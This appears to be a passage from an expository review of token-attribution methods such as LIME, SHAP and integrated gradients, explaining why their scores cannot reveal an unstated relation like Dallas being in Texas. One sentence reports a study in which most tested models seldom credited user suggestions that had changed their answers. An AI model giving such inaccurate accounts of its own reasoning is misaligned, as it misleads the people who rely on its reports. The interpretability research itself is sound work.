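# Limits of Token Attribution for Explaining a Language Model's Background Knowledge of Relations

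## Token attribution and knowledge that is not in the prompt

Token-attribution methods explain a language model's output by giving each piece of the prompt a number for how much it contributed to that output. The best-known methods are LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017). Researchers built them for classifiers of images, text and tables, and later adapted them to language models.

Token attribution methods run into difficulty on a prompt as short as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A capable model correctly continues with "Austin". A person working out the answer would think of Texas, but the word "Texas" isn't in the prompt. An attribution method can score "capital", "state" and "Dallas", but it can't score Texas or the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

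The example is now standard. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses it to illustrate a set of 100 similar questions put to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Both papers report traces of "Texas" inside the model they studied, whereas token attribution deals only with the words of the prompt.

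### What the model computes, and what it knows

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and special characters. "Dallas" may be one token, while a rarer place name may be three. Many attribution studies score whole words because people find them easier to read, and the difference hardly matters here.

The model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a sequence. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) writes the probability that token $i$ is $t_i$, given all the tokens before it, as $p_{LM}(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$. In the running example, the number to explain is the probability of "Austin" after the eight words of the prompt. A longer answer also has a single probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An attribution method can therefore treat the model as a function $f$ that turns a prompt into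 one number, and examine how that number depends on the prompt's parts.

Background knowledge enters through $f$ itself. A relational fact has the form subject, relation, object, as in (Dallas, located in, Texas) or (Texas, capital, Austin). It is separate from any sentence that expresses it, so it stays the same when the wording changes. *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, a 2025 paper on memorised facts, gives about twenty templates that express the capital relation in quite different words, each with a slot for the subject. They range from "The capital of {subject} is" to "What metropolis has been established as the capital of {subject}?"

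*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) defines parametric knowledge as what a model learns in training and stores in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. "Background knowledge" means the same thing. Context knowledge is what the model can read in the prompt, such as a news article the user pastes in or a document a search tool retrieves.

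*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "contribute": a passage's text may contribute to an answer, or the knowledge in the passage may. The two meanings agree when the passage is the only source of that knowledge, but differ when the model also holds it in its weights. In the paper's example, a page of software documentation correctly states that a certain command works in version 1 of the data-analysis library pandas. The page supports the answer, but a model that already knows the command will answer the same way without the page, so the page may get a score near zero. The Dallas prompt is the extreme case, because the knowledge that Dallas is in Texas presumably matters a great deal, but no text in the prompt states it.

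### How the methods arrive at a score

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, describe the general form of token attribution. The input $x$ consists of words $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the model produces $f(x)$, and the method assigns each word a relevance score $R(x_i)$. They sort the methods into four families by whether they perturb the input, fit a simpler stand-in model, use gradients, or pass the output score back through the network layer by layer. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses the same four families for current chat models and notes that the newest methods mix several of them.

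**Leave-one-out** is the simplest method. It deletes one word at a time from the full prompt, reruns the model, and records how far the probability of the original answer falls. Zhao and colleagues point out that its weakness is treating words as independent of one another. If a prompt mentions Dallas twice, deleting either mention may change almost nothing, so both can score near zero even though the answer depends on one of them being there.

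**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deletes several words at a time. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the method for any classifier, and it can be applied here by using the probability of "Austin" as the output.

1. Write the prompt as a row of ones, one for each word. A zero will mean that the word is absent.
2. Make many damaged copies. For each copy, pick at random how many words to keep, then pick at random which. One copy might read "capital state Dallas is", another "The of containing".
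3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability of "Austin".
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the full prompt. The formula is $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance (for text, a measure of how far the two sets of words diverge) and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
5. Fit a linear model, which predicts the probability by adding up one coefficient for each word present. The fit minimises the weighted squared error, and a cap $K$ limits how many words may have a coefficient other than zero.

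The coefficients are the explanation. If copies of the prompt that contain "Dallas" tend to produce "Austin" and copies without it do not, "Dallas" gets a large positive coefficient. The stand-in model only has to be accurate for prompts close to this one, which is why the method is called "local".

Most of LIME's computing time goes to step 3. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME with 5,000 copies in under three seconds on a conventional classifier, but this would take far longer on a large language model. Later versions use fewer copies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the same kind of sparse linear model to whole sentences of a document, and in one example 32 damaged copies were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

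The LIME paper says that the chosen parts of an input cannot express some model behaviour, a limit that bears directly on the Dallas example. It describes an image model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". LIME explains images by switching patches on and off, and no patch is responsible for the tint, since the tint is in all of them. A relation missing from the prompt is a harder case of the same problem, because the sepia tone is at least present in the image.

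**SHAP** starts from a complaint about LIME's settings. The distance weights, the width $\sigma$ and the cap $K$ are all somewhat arbitrary, and different choices give different scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, asked instead which scores would satisfy a few conditions that anyone might want, and found the answer in cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the words are the players and the winnings are the probability of "Austin". The Shapley value of word $i$ is

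$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all words in the prompt, $S$ runs over every set of words that leaves out word $i$, $|S|$ is the number of words in $S$, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present.

The bracket is the gain from adding word $i$ to a particular partial prompt. The fraction in front is easier to grasp than it looks. Imagine revealing the words of the prompt in a random order: the fraction is the chance that exactly the words in $S$ come up before word $i$. So the Shapley value is the average gain from revealing that word, over all possible orders. With eight words, the gain over an empty prompt has weight 1/8, and the gain over each partial prompt of one word has weight 1/56. (A numerical calculation on a smaller case comes with the theory.)

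Three conditions single out these scores among all methods that explain an output as a sum of one number per feature:

- Local accuracy: the scores, plus a base value for the empty prompt, add up exactly to the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a word's gain stays the same or rises in every setting, its score must not fall.

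Missingness is a reasonable requirement, and by definition it means that if "Texas" is listed as a feature absent from the prompt, its score must be zero. Local accuracy leaves no part of the output to attribute to "Texas" either, because the base value and the scores of the words in the prompt already add up to the entire output.

The exact formula needs a run of the model for every subset of the words. That is 256 runs for the Dallas prompt and about $10^{30}$ for a prompt of 100 words, so in practice SHAP estimates the values. Kernel SHAP, one of the estimators that Lundberg and Lee introduced, keeps LIME's regression but replaces its distance weights with the one set of weights that recovers Shapley values. A copy with one word left or one word missing isolates a single word's effect, so for an eight-word prompt it gets twenty times the weight of a copy with four words left. *Investigating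 Linguistic Steering*, a 2026 study of how adjectives affect model outputs, describes TokenSHAP, a 2024 method by Goldshmidt and Horovicz that instead estimates Shapley values for a prompt's tokens by random sampling.

Some commercial services return only text, without probabilities. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes one workaround, which is to compare the wording of the answer to each damaged prompt with that of the original answer and use the similarity in place of the missing probability.

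All of these procedures depend on what "absent" means. Each method measures contributions against a reference input, called its baseline, which may be an empty prompt, a row of mask symbols or an average over other texts. Zhao and colleagues say that nobody knows how to pick the right one. Deleting words also produces strange inputs. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT movie reviews with words missing. It sometimes refused to answer, and they had to tell it to do its best whether or not the sentence made sense. A score from such runs partly reflects how the model handles incomplete sentences.

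**Integrated gradients** avoids deletion. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline, which for text can be a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation, and move in a straight line to the real input. At each step they measure the gradient, that is, how steeply the output responds to each input dimension, and they add up the results:

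$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x'$ is the baseline and $\alpha$ marks the position along the line. The method takes 20 to 300 runs and, like SHAP, produces scores that add up to the change in output, but it needs access to the model's gradients, which closed commercial models do not provide. It also satisfies implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same outputs on every input get the same scores, however they work inside. Its inventors consider this a virtue. It also means that integrated gradients cannot distinguish a network that memorised "Dallas, capital, Austin" as a stock phrase from one that uses Texas as an intermediate step, if the two give the same outputs on every input.

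Researchers have long suspected that single words are too small a unit for attribution. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a comparison from 2026, also covers methods that score pairs and spans of tokens to catch effects that appear only when words occur together. A score for the pair "capital" and "Dallas" is more informative than two separate scores, but it is still a score for words in the prompt.

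### Three kinds of missing relation

"The model used something that was not in the prompt" can describe at least three situations, and each causes a different problem for token scores.

In the mildest case, the prompt leaves out a single fact. The prompt "The capital of France is" contains the subject and names the relation, and the answer, "Paris", supplies the object. Only the link between subject and object is missing, and a reader who knows the fact will fill it in without noticing. Deleting "France" should make "Paris" much less likely, and deleting "capital" probably should too, so both words would rightly get high scores. But a model that had the fact wrong and answered "Lyon" could produce much the same scores, so they show which words the answer depends on but not what the model believes about them.

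The Dallas prompt needs a chain of two facts, (Dallas, located in, Texas) and (Texas, capital, Austin). Texas is the bridge entity, which links the question to the answer but appears in neither. Patel and colleagues built all 100 of their questions this way, half with an American state as the bridge and half with a country. The bridge entity is now missing as well as a link, and the reader can no longer be sure that the model used it. Lindsey and colleagues note that a model might instead have met a similar sentence in training and memorised how it ends. Token attribution would give "Dallas" a high score in either case.

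Some background knowledge consists of everyday rules rather than triples about named things. In the prompt "She left the ice cube in a hot pan, and a minute later the pan held a little", the natural next word is "water", because ice melts when heated. This rule covers many cases and can be phrased as "heat melts ice" or as a statement about melting points, so there is no agreed missing word to look for. An investigator first has to decide what the relation is, whereas in the Dallas example they can at least ask whether "Texas" played a part.

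Models may rely most on background knowledge when they answer common-sense questions. Augenstein reports that when models check factual claims against documents, they often favour the document if it conflicts with what they learned in training. Such conflicts are rarer on common-sense questions, where models rely more often on what they learned in training.

### What would count as a good explanation

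People judge explanations by their faithfulness, which is how accurately they reflect what the model did, and their plausibility, which is how convincing they sound to a person. These standards are easy to confuse. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, describe the tension between them as an old problem that language models make worse.

The LIME paper has a good example of an explanation that is faithful but seems implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it was right 94% of the time on messages it had not seen. A plausible explanation of its predictions would cite religious vocabulary, but LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The explanation was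 useful because it faithfully showed that the classifier had learned the wrong thing. Token attribution works best in cases like this, where the problem comes from a word in the input.

The usual tests of faithfulness are based on the principle that, as Huang and colleagues put it, changing a feature marked as significant in the explanation should markedly change the prediction. An explanation of "Austin" that highlights "Dallas" and "capital" would very likely pass. Omitting Texas would not lower its score, because a test that works by removing words from the prompt cannot measure the effect of something that was never in the prompt. Trinh and colleagues object to two common metrics on related grounds. Because these metrics also work by removal, a method can do well on them even if its attribution scores are wrong for anything the model already knows.

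In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) noted that two research communities used "attribution" to mean different things. Contributive attribution identifies what caused the model's output, while corroborative attribution identifies what supports the output as true, whether or not the model used it. Worledge and colleagues defined contributive attribution for training documents, by asking how the output would differ if the model had trained without a given document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended this idea to text in the prompt.

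Suppose someone asks a model for the diameter of the moon and it answers 3,475 kilometres. An astronomy page with the same figure corroborates the answer, even if the page was in neither the model's training data nor its prompt. The page would equally corroborate the same answer from any other model. Now suppose a model misreads a sentence in a news article and writes something false. Corroborative attribution would find nothing in the article, because no sentence there supports the false statement. Contributive attribution would identify the sentence that the model misread.

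Agreement between a source and an answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer depended on the source. Models' own accounts of this dependence are also unreliable. *Did the Model Use That?*, a 2026 study, tested eleven leading models on questions in which users had included suggestions. When a suggestion changed the answer, responses from nine of the models credited it in only 1% to 31% of cases.

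LIME, SHAP and similar methods provide contributive attribution. A high score for "Dallas" is a causal claim that "Austin" would have been less likely without this word. The score is not evidence that "Austin" is correct. An atlas would provide that evidence, but no information about the model. Someone who asks why the model answered "Austin" usually wants to know both which fact the model relied on and how that fact makes the answer right. Here, the natural candidate for both is that Dallas is in Texas.

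Attribution methods can register background knowledge in one way, by giving low scores to the text the model was given. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that if a model draws on its training instead of the article in front of it, their method should credit no part of the article. That result would suggest that the model used knowledge from outside the article, but not which knowledge. It is also ambiguous, since by the argument of Trinh and colleagues a low score can mean either that a passage was irrelevant or that the model already knew its contents. Even this limited inference is unavailable for the Dallas prompt, which contains no article, only a question whose words will score high. The relation that decides the answer is not among those words, so it is unclear what a reader can learn from their scores.

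## What theory says a token score can represent

A calculation small enough to do by hand shows what the scores for the Dallas prompt contain. Suppose an attribution method can remove only two words, "Dallas" and "capital", and always leaves the other six in place. The probabilities of "Austin" below are invented for the example:

- neither word present: 0.01
- only "Dallas" present: 0.05
- only "capital" present: 0.03
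- both present: 0.91

The Shapley value averages a word's gain over all possible orders, and two words have only two. If "Dallas" comes first, it raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.05. If it comes after "capital", it raises the probability from 0.03 to 0.91. The same steps give the score for "capital":

$$\phi_{\text{Dallas}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.05-0.01)+(0.91-0.03)\bigr] = 0.46$$

$$\phi_{\text{capital}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.03-0.01)+(0.91-0.05)\bigr] = 0.44$$

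The scores add up to 0.90, which is the whole rise from 0.01 to 0.91. Yet neither word achieves much alone. "Dallas" adds 0.04 to the empty case and "capital" adds 0.02. The remaining 0.84 is the interaction, the part of the effect that appears only when both words are there:

$$0.91 - 0.05 - 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.84$$

The Shapley rule splits the interaction equally, so each word gets 0.42 from it. The score of 0.46 for "Dallas" is therefore 0.04 from the word alone and 0.42 from the interaction, but a reader who sees only the 0.46 can't recover that breakdown. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) argues more generally that a large single-feature score may come from the feature alone or from its combination with its neighbours, and that the score doesn't show which.

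Other invented probabilities show how much the scores can hide. All three rows below give "Dallas" 0.46 and "capital" 0.44.

| How the words work | Neither | "Dallas" only | "capital" only | Both | Interaction | Fall when "Dallas" is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs the other | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Their effects add up | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.46 |
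| Either is enough | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 | −0.92 | 0 |

In the last row, deleting "Dallas" from the full prompt changes nothing, even though "Dallas" has the same score there as in the row where deleting it eliminates the answer.

Splitting credit equally between inputs is a convention. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. The Shapley rule assigns half of the result to each input. Integrated gradients assigns all of it to the input that ends at 1, because that input sets the minimum along the whole path. Sundararajan and colleagues say the choice between these answers seems somewhat subjective.

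### Two models with the same scores

Two different models could produce the first row of the table. The two-step model stores (Dallas, located in, Texas) and (Texas, capital, Austin), and it reaches "Austin" by way of Texas. The direct model stores a single link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". It may also have learned that Dallas is in Texas, and may say so when asked, but it doesn't use that fact to answer the question about the capital.

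LIME, SHAP and leave-one-out use only the model's outputs on full and partial prompts. Both models produce the same four outputs, so their token scores and interaction are also the same. No other formula that uses only these four outputs can distinguish the two models.

A change to the stored fact would separate them. Suppose an engineer could rewrite "Dallas is in Texas" as "Dallas is in Georgia" in the weights of each model and leave everything else alone. The two-step model would now answer "Atlanta", provided it knows the capital of Georgia. The direct model would still answer "Austin". The relation is thus a cause of the answer in the two-step model and irrelevant in the direct one, and the original token scores are blind to the difference. (Interventions on real models, which are messier than this, come under "Evidence from inside the model".)

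The two models may well behave differently on some other prompt that a patient investigator would find. But the scores for the Dallas prompt depend only on that prompt and its damaged copies, so finding the difference takes a new experiment. If the models agree on every possible prompt, no test of their outputs can distinguish them.

Integrated gradients uses the model's internal derivatives, yet implementation invariance means that it too gives both models the same scores if they compute the same function. The reason is the chain rule of calculus. Let $x$ be one of the numbers that represent "Dallas", $h$ an internal quantity that represents Texas in the two-step model, and $f$ the output. If the influence of $x$ runs entirely through $h$, then

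$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}$$

The two factors on the right involve Texas, but their product is only the sensitivity of the output to the input. The direct model has the same sensitivity without any $h$. Integrated gradients adds up these products along its path, so its scores are the same with or without the intermediate step.

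Sundararajan and colleagues made implementation invariance an axiom because they define attribution as assigning credit for an output to the inputs, and this definition doesn't mention how the network is built. They also argue that scores should not depend on arbitrary details of training. A large network often has more parameters than it needs, so two different settings of them can compute the same function, and the random starting point may determine which one training reaches. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that also satisfy the axiom.

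This requirement is sensible for finding out which pixels an image classifier responds to, but it excludes the information that would show which stored fact produced "Austin".

Dropping the axiom doesn't solve the problem. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass the output score back through the network one layer at a time, both violate the axiom. They replace derivatives with finite differences, for which the chain rule fails in general, so their scores could differ between the two-step model and the direct model. But the difference would appear as a larger or smaller number on "Dallas" or "capital", and a reader couldn't tell that the Texas step had caused it.

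### Where background knowledge leaves traces

Background knowledge affects every number in the table, since a model that had learned nothing would not favour "Austin" under any conditions. The baseline value and the interaction are especially easy to connect with background knowledge.

The baseline value is the 0.01 that remains when both words are absent. Suppose a different model had trained mostly on Texan newspapers and gave "Austin" a probability of 0.40 before seeing either word. If the full prompt still produced 0.91, the two words' scores would add up to only 0.51, because the model already gave the answer a higher probability without them. But the 0.40 would combine everything that favours "Austin" in their absence, including how often the name occurs in the training text and the effect of the other six words, without identifying any particular fact.

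The interaction is more specific. Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs*, use interactions to estimate how much of an answer comes from memory. They take the log-odds of the next word, $v(x) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and write it as a sum:

$$v(x) = v(x_\emptyset) + \sum_S I_{\text{and}}(S) + \sum_S I_{\text{or}}(S)$$

The term $v(x_\emptyset)$ is the output when every word is masked. Each $I_{\text{and}}(S)$ is an effect that occurs only when all the words in the set $S$ are present, as "piece", "of" and "cake" together suggest that something is easy. Each $I_{\text{or}}(S)$ is an effect that any one word in $S$ can produce, as either "happy" or "excited" makes a sentence positive.

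Lou and colleagues then divide a prompt into a premise and a question. In one example, the premise is that Caren works at a school as a teacher, and the question asks for the job of her colleague Emily. They run the model on the question alone and count the resulting interactions as memorised knowledge. They attribute changes from adding the premise mainly to reasoning from the context, but put disturbances from irrelevant text, such as a remark that John likes singing, in a third category.

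The Dallas prompt has no premise, so this scheme would assign all of its interactions to memory. That classification is reasonable and more informative than a list of single-word scores, but it does not distinguish the two-step model from the direct model. The two-step model's use of Texas to join two facts would count as memory, just like the direct model's stock association. Lou and colleagues admit that there is no clear boundary between memory and reasoning, because a model's reasoning patterns also come from training.

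The interaction also can't identify the relation, because it consists only of a set of words and a number, such as {"Dallas", "capital"} and 0.84. The set contains neither "located in" nor "Texas". Someone who knows American geography will think of Texas on seeing the pair, but that knowledge comes from the reader. If the prompt were about an obscure village, or if the model had stored a false location for it, the reader couldn't infer the stored location from the pair.

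A large interaction can also reflect the model's knowledge of English grammar rather than a fact about the world. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Single-word methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", though neither word is complimentary by itself, whereas an interaction method identifies the pair as a double negative.

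### Methods that score combinations of words

Interaction methods partly remedy the limits of single-word scores and would distinguish the three rows of the table. Their main difficulty is the number of combinations, and earlier methods could handle only about 20 inputs.

SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, scales to about 1,000 input features. It assumes that only a few combinations matter much. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a scheme engineers normally use to recover a message from a noisy channel. It then treats the model's outputs on the masked prompts as a noisy signal and decodes the important combinations from it. On film reviews and two kinds of reading-comprehension question, SPEX predicted the model's output on randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than methods that score features one at a time.

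One of the comprehension sets was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In an example with 128 sentences, the interaction that SPEX ranked highest consisted of the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. SPEX succeeded in finding a chain of facts, but every fact in it was in the prompt.

A second case from Kang and colleagues comes closer to background knowledge. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a twisted version of the trolley problem, the ethical puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley to save five people. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever might strain the reader's muscles. When asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true or false, the model wrongly chose "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley".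 SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever".

Kang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model may have been over-fitted to the original puzzle. Their reading is plausible, and this is probably the best illustration of how an interaction can expose something learned in training. But the method returned only four words from the prompt. The researchers connected those words with the famous puzzle because they knew it, and they would need a further experiment to confirm that the model's error came from that puzzle.

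Computation remains an obstacle, since SPEX needs roughly 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions of up to five features among 100. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this by a factor of about ten. Their method uses the fact that when a large combination of words matters, the smaller combinations inside it usually matter too. It fits small decision trees, which are good at learning this nested pattern, to the model's outputs and then reads the interactions off the trees. It reproduced the model's outputs about 20% more faithfully than single-feature scores did. Butler and colleagues say that their method finds which combinations of inputs matter, and that research on the model's internals has to establish how the model computes with them.

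Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, break a score down in another way, by measuring how much one word changes the score of another. In the invented example, "Dallas" scores 0.04 when "capital" is absent and 0.46 when it is present, so "capital" is responsible for 0.42 of the score for "Dallas". The calculation also works for gradient-based methods, where the influence can be stronger in one direction than in the other. In a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that adds integers, a number's score came mostly from its interaction with the minus sign in front of it. The method describes the words in the prompt more fully but adds no information about facts outside it.

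Jumelet and Zuidema tested how faithfully several methods detect interactions in a setting where they knew the right answer. They trained small networks to perfect accuracy on artificial languages with simple rules. In one language, a string was valid only if its first two symbols matched, so a faithful method had to rank the interaction between those two symbols highest. They scored the methods from 0 to 1, with chance at about 0.5.

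The results depended heavily on the baseline. Replacing pairs of symbols with zeros scored 0.49, no better than chance, while replacing them with symbols from other valid strings scored a perfect 1.00. In a language of nested brackets, an interaction version of the Shapley value scored 0.583 with zeros and 0.999 when each bracket was replaced with one of the other type.

Jumelet and Zuidema then used RoBERTa, a real language model, to judge whether English sentences were acceptable, and compared its word interactions with the grammatical structure of each sentence. The best score was 0.757. The zero baseline, which had done badly on the artificial languages, was now among the best. They could not be sure that RoBERTa relied on grammatical structure, so a score below 1 is hard to interpret. Still, the reversal is a reason to be careful about choosing a baseline on a toy problem and then using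 it on a language model. The interacting items in this test were all in the input, and a relation outside the input is harder to identify.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

The two-model argument requires only a pair of models and applies to any prompt with an unstated relation. Theorems about much larger classes of models address the more basic question of how much can be learned from a score about the features that *are* in the input.

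Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a person who tries to infer from an attribution score how a small change in one feature would affect the model's output. A bank customer, for example, might ask whether a higher income would improve their chance of getting a loan. The person must choose between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", using only the score.

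The main theorem covers attribution methods that have two properties. *Completeness* is another name for local accuracy, the adding-up condition on SHAP scores. *Linearity* here means that if the model is just a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

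- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range that the person is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size qualify.

Under these conditions, for any test based on the scores,

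$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model in the class. A coin flip gets 0.5 on both and so reaches the limit. The proof constructs a model with any chosen local behaviour and any chosen score, which is possible because changing the model far from the input can change the score without affecting behaviour nearby. A model that rises near the input and one that falls there can therefore have the same score.

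The table of invented probabilities shows a similar problem, since the same score of 0.46 went with falls of 0.88, 0.46 and 0. But the theorem doesn't transfer directly to word deletion, because a word that is either present or absent has only two values, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few. The theorem seems to fit a prompt position that could hold any of thousands of tokens better. If so, the score for "Dallas" gives no general guarantee about what the model would do with "Houston" or "Atlanta" in its place.

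The scores can't name Texas, and the theorem means a reader also can't rely on them to infer how the model would treat other cities, and from that what it has learned about cities and states. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds for every model in a rich class, so the inference could still work for trained language models, which may be better behaved than the worst case.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks show such good behaviour. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and used the scores to guess whether an output would rise and whether it was sensitive to a feature. Guesses based on SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as random guesses in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but not on images. None of the networks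 was a language model, so the experiments do not settle the case of the Dallas prompt.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more generally whether readers of an explanation learn anything about the model beyond its prediction. Their test has four steps.

1. Start with a class of functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees.
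2. Keep the functions that give the same prediction as the model on the input in question.
3. From these, keep only the functions that would also receive the same explanation.
4. Compare the two sets by their Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. The explanation is informative if the second set is strictly less able to do so.

By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP scores at one input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can isolate any other points in tiny regions and assign them any labels without changing the scores. If the trees' depth is limited, SHAP is informative given a large enough sample of points. Similarly, plain gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions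 in general but informative about functions whose gradients are bounded and change slowly.

The title goes somewhat further than the proofs. Günther and colleagues show, for instance, that an if-then rule that holds without exception in a region is informative even about trees of unlimited depth. They say that integrated gradients may behave differently from plain gradients, but leave the question open. Their mathematics deals with rows of numerical features, and they do not determine whether trained language models form a "simple" class. They also use "uninformative" in a technical sense, in which an uninformative explanation may still rule out some functions, as long as the remaining ones are just as flexible as before.

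For unstated relations, the most important point is that the test compares functions, and the two-step model and the direct model may compute the same function. If they do, then even an explanation that ruled out every function except the right one could not distinguish between them. Günther and colleagues recommend making the model simpler or the explanation richer. Either change could therefore help a reader predict what the model will answer to other prompts without revealing whether the model used Texas.

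*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time, where stability means agreement across different trained models. Words in natural prompts are strongly correlated, so rankings from two equally good models might well differ on which word matters most. This problem is separate from the question of what the prompt leaves out.

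### Narrower questions that scores can answer

None of these arguments shows that token attribution is useless. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that methods applied after training can succeed in principle but are not guaranteed to, because standard training rewards a model only for its predictions, not for being explainable. The practical question is therefore which uses are safe.

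Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then testing the model for that directly. They prove that this works if there is a limit on how fast the model's output can change. In their example, which tests whether any of ten pixels in a watermark affects a classifier, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a real effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Simple questions about a prompt can take far fewer runs. To learn whether "Austin" depends on the presence of "Dallas", one can delete the word and run the model once more. In the first row of the table, the probability falls from 0.91 to 0.03, which is a better answer to the question than the Shapley value of 0.46.

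Günther and colleagues anticipate a related objection, that a local explanation is meant to account for only one decision, not to reveal the whole function. They reply that explanation algorithms compute their scores by running the model on other inputs, so it is fair to ask what the scores reveal about those inputs. Both sides have a point. A score of 0.46 correctly summarizes four outputs, but a reader goes wrong by using it to answer a question that those outputs don't settle.

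Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes that every attribution should come with a statement of the question it answers. The statement has five parts:

- the quantity being explained, such as a probability or its logarithm
- what stays fixed during the calculation
- the output being explained, such as one token or a whole answer
- the process by which the model generates text
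- the features that are eligible to receive a score

The last item has a large effect in practice because a language model's own earlier words become part of its input as it writes. If a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", an attribution for "noir" may mostly credit "Le chien est". If only the English prompt is eligible, the credit moves to "black". Nguyen used integrated gradients to measure this on 120 factual questions with OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, and found that the model's own generated words received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. The 25% is the question's correct share when generated words are also eligible for credit, but it doesn't show that the question hardly mattered to the answer.

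*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics of these methods, likewise lists choosing the output and the input unit among the unsolved problems of attribution for language models. A unit can be part of a word, a sentence, a whole document or the hidden instructions a company places before the user's text.

A well-specified question about the Dallas prompt is how much "Dallas" and "capital" each contribute to the probability of "Austin" as the next word, with the other six words fixed and the contributions averaged over both orders. The scores 0.46 and 0.44 are a complete answer to that question. Such questions are often worth asking, for example when a developer suspects that a classifier relies on message headers, or wants to know which retrieved sentence led to a false claim.

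Token attribution can't show whether the answer depended on Dallas being in Texas, because it scores only input tokens and the relation isn't one of them. If the model writes "Dallas is in Texas" before it answers, "Texas" becomes an input to the next step and can receive a score. But that score would measure the influence of the written word, and the model might have answered "Austin" from its weights without it. To test the relation itself, an investigator has to alter either what the prompt says about Dallas or what the model has stored.

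## Experiments that change the prompt

Anyone who can query a model can change its prompt and compare the answers, even without access to the weights. Most such experiments delete text, as LIME and SHAP do, and deletion works well when the answer depends on a passage in the prompt. To test a relation that the prompt doesn't state, a researcher usually has to replace or add text.

### Adapting LIME and SHAP to generated text

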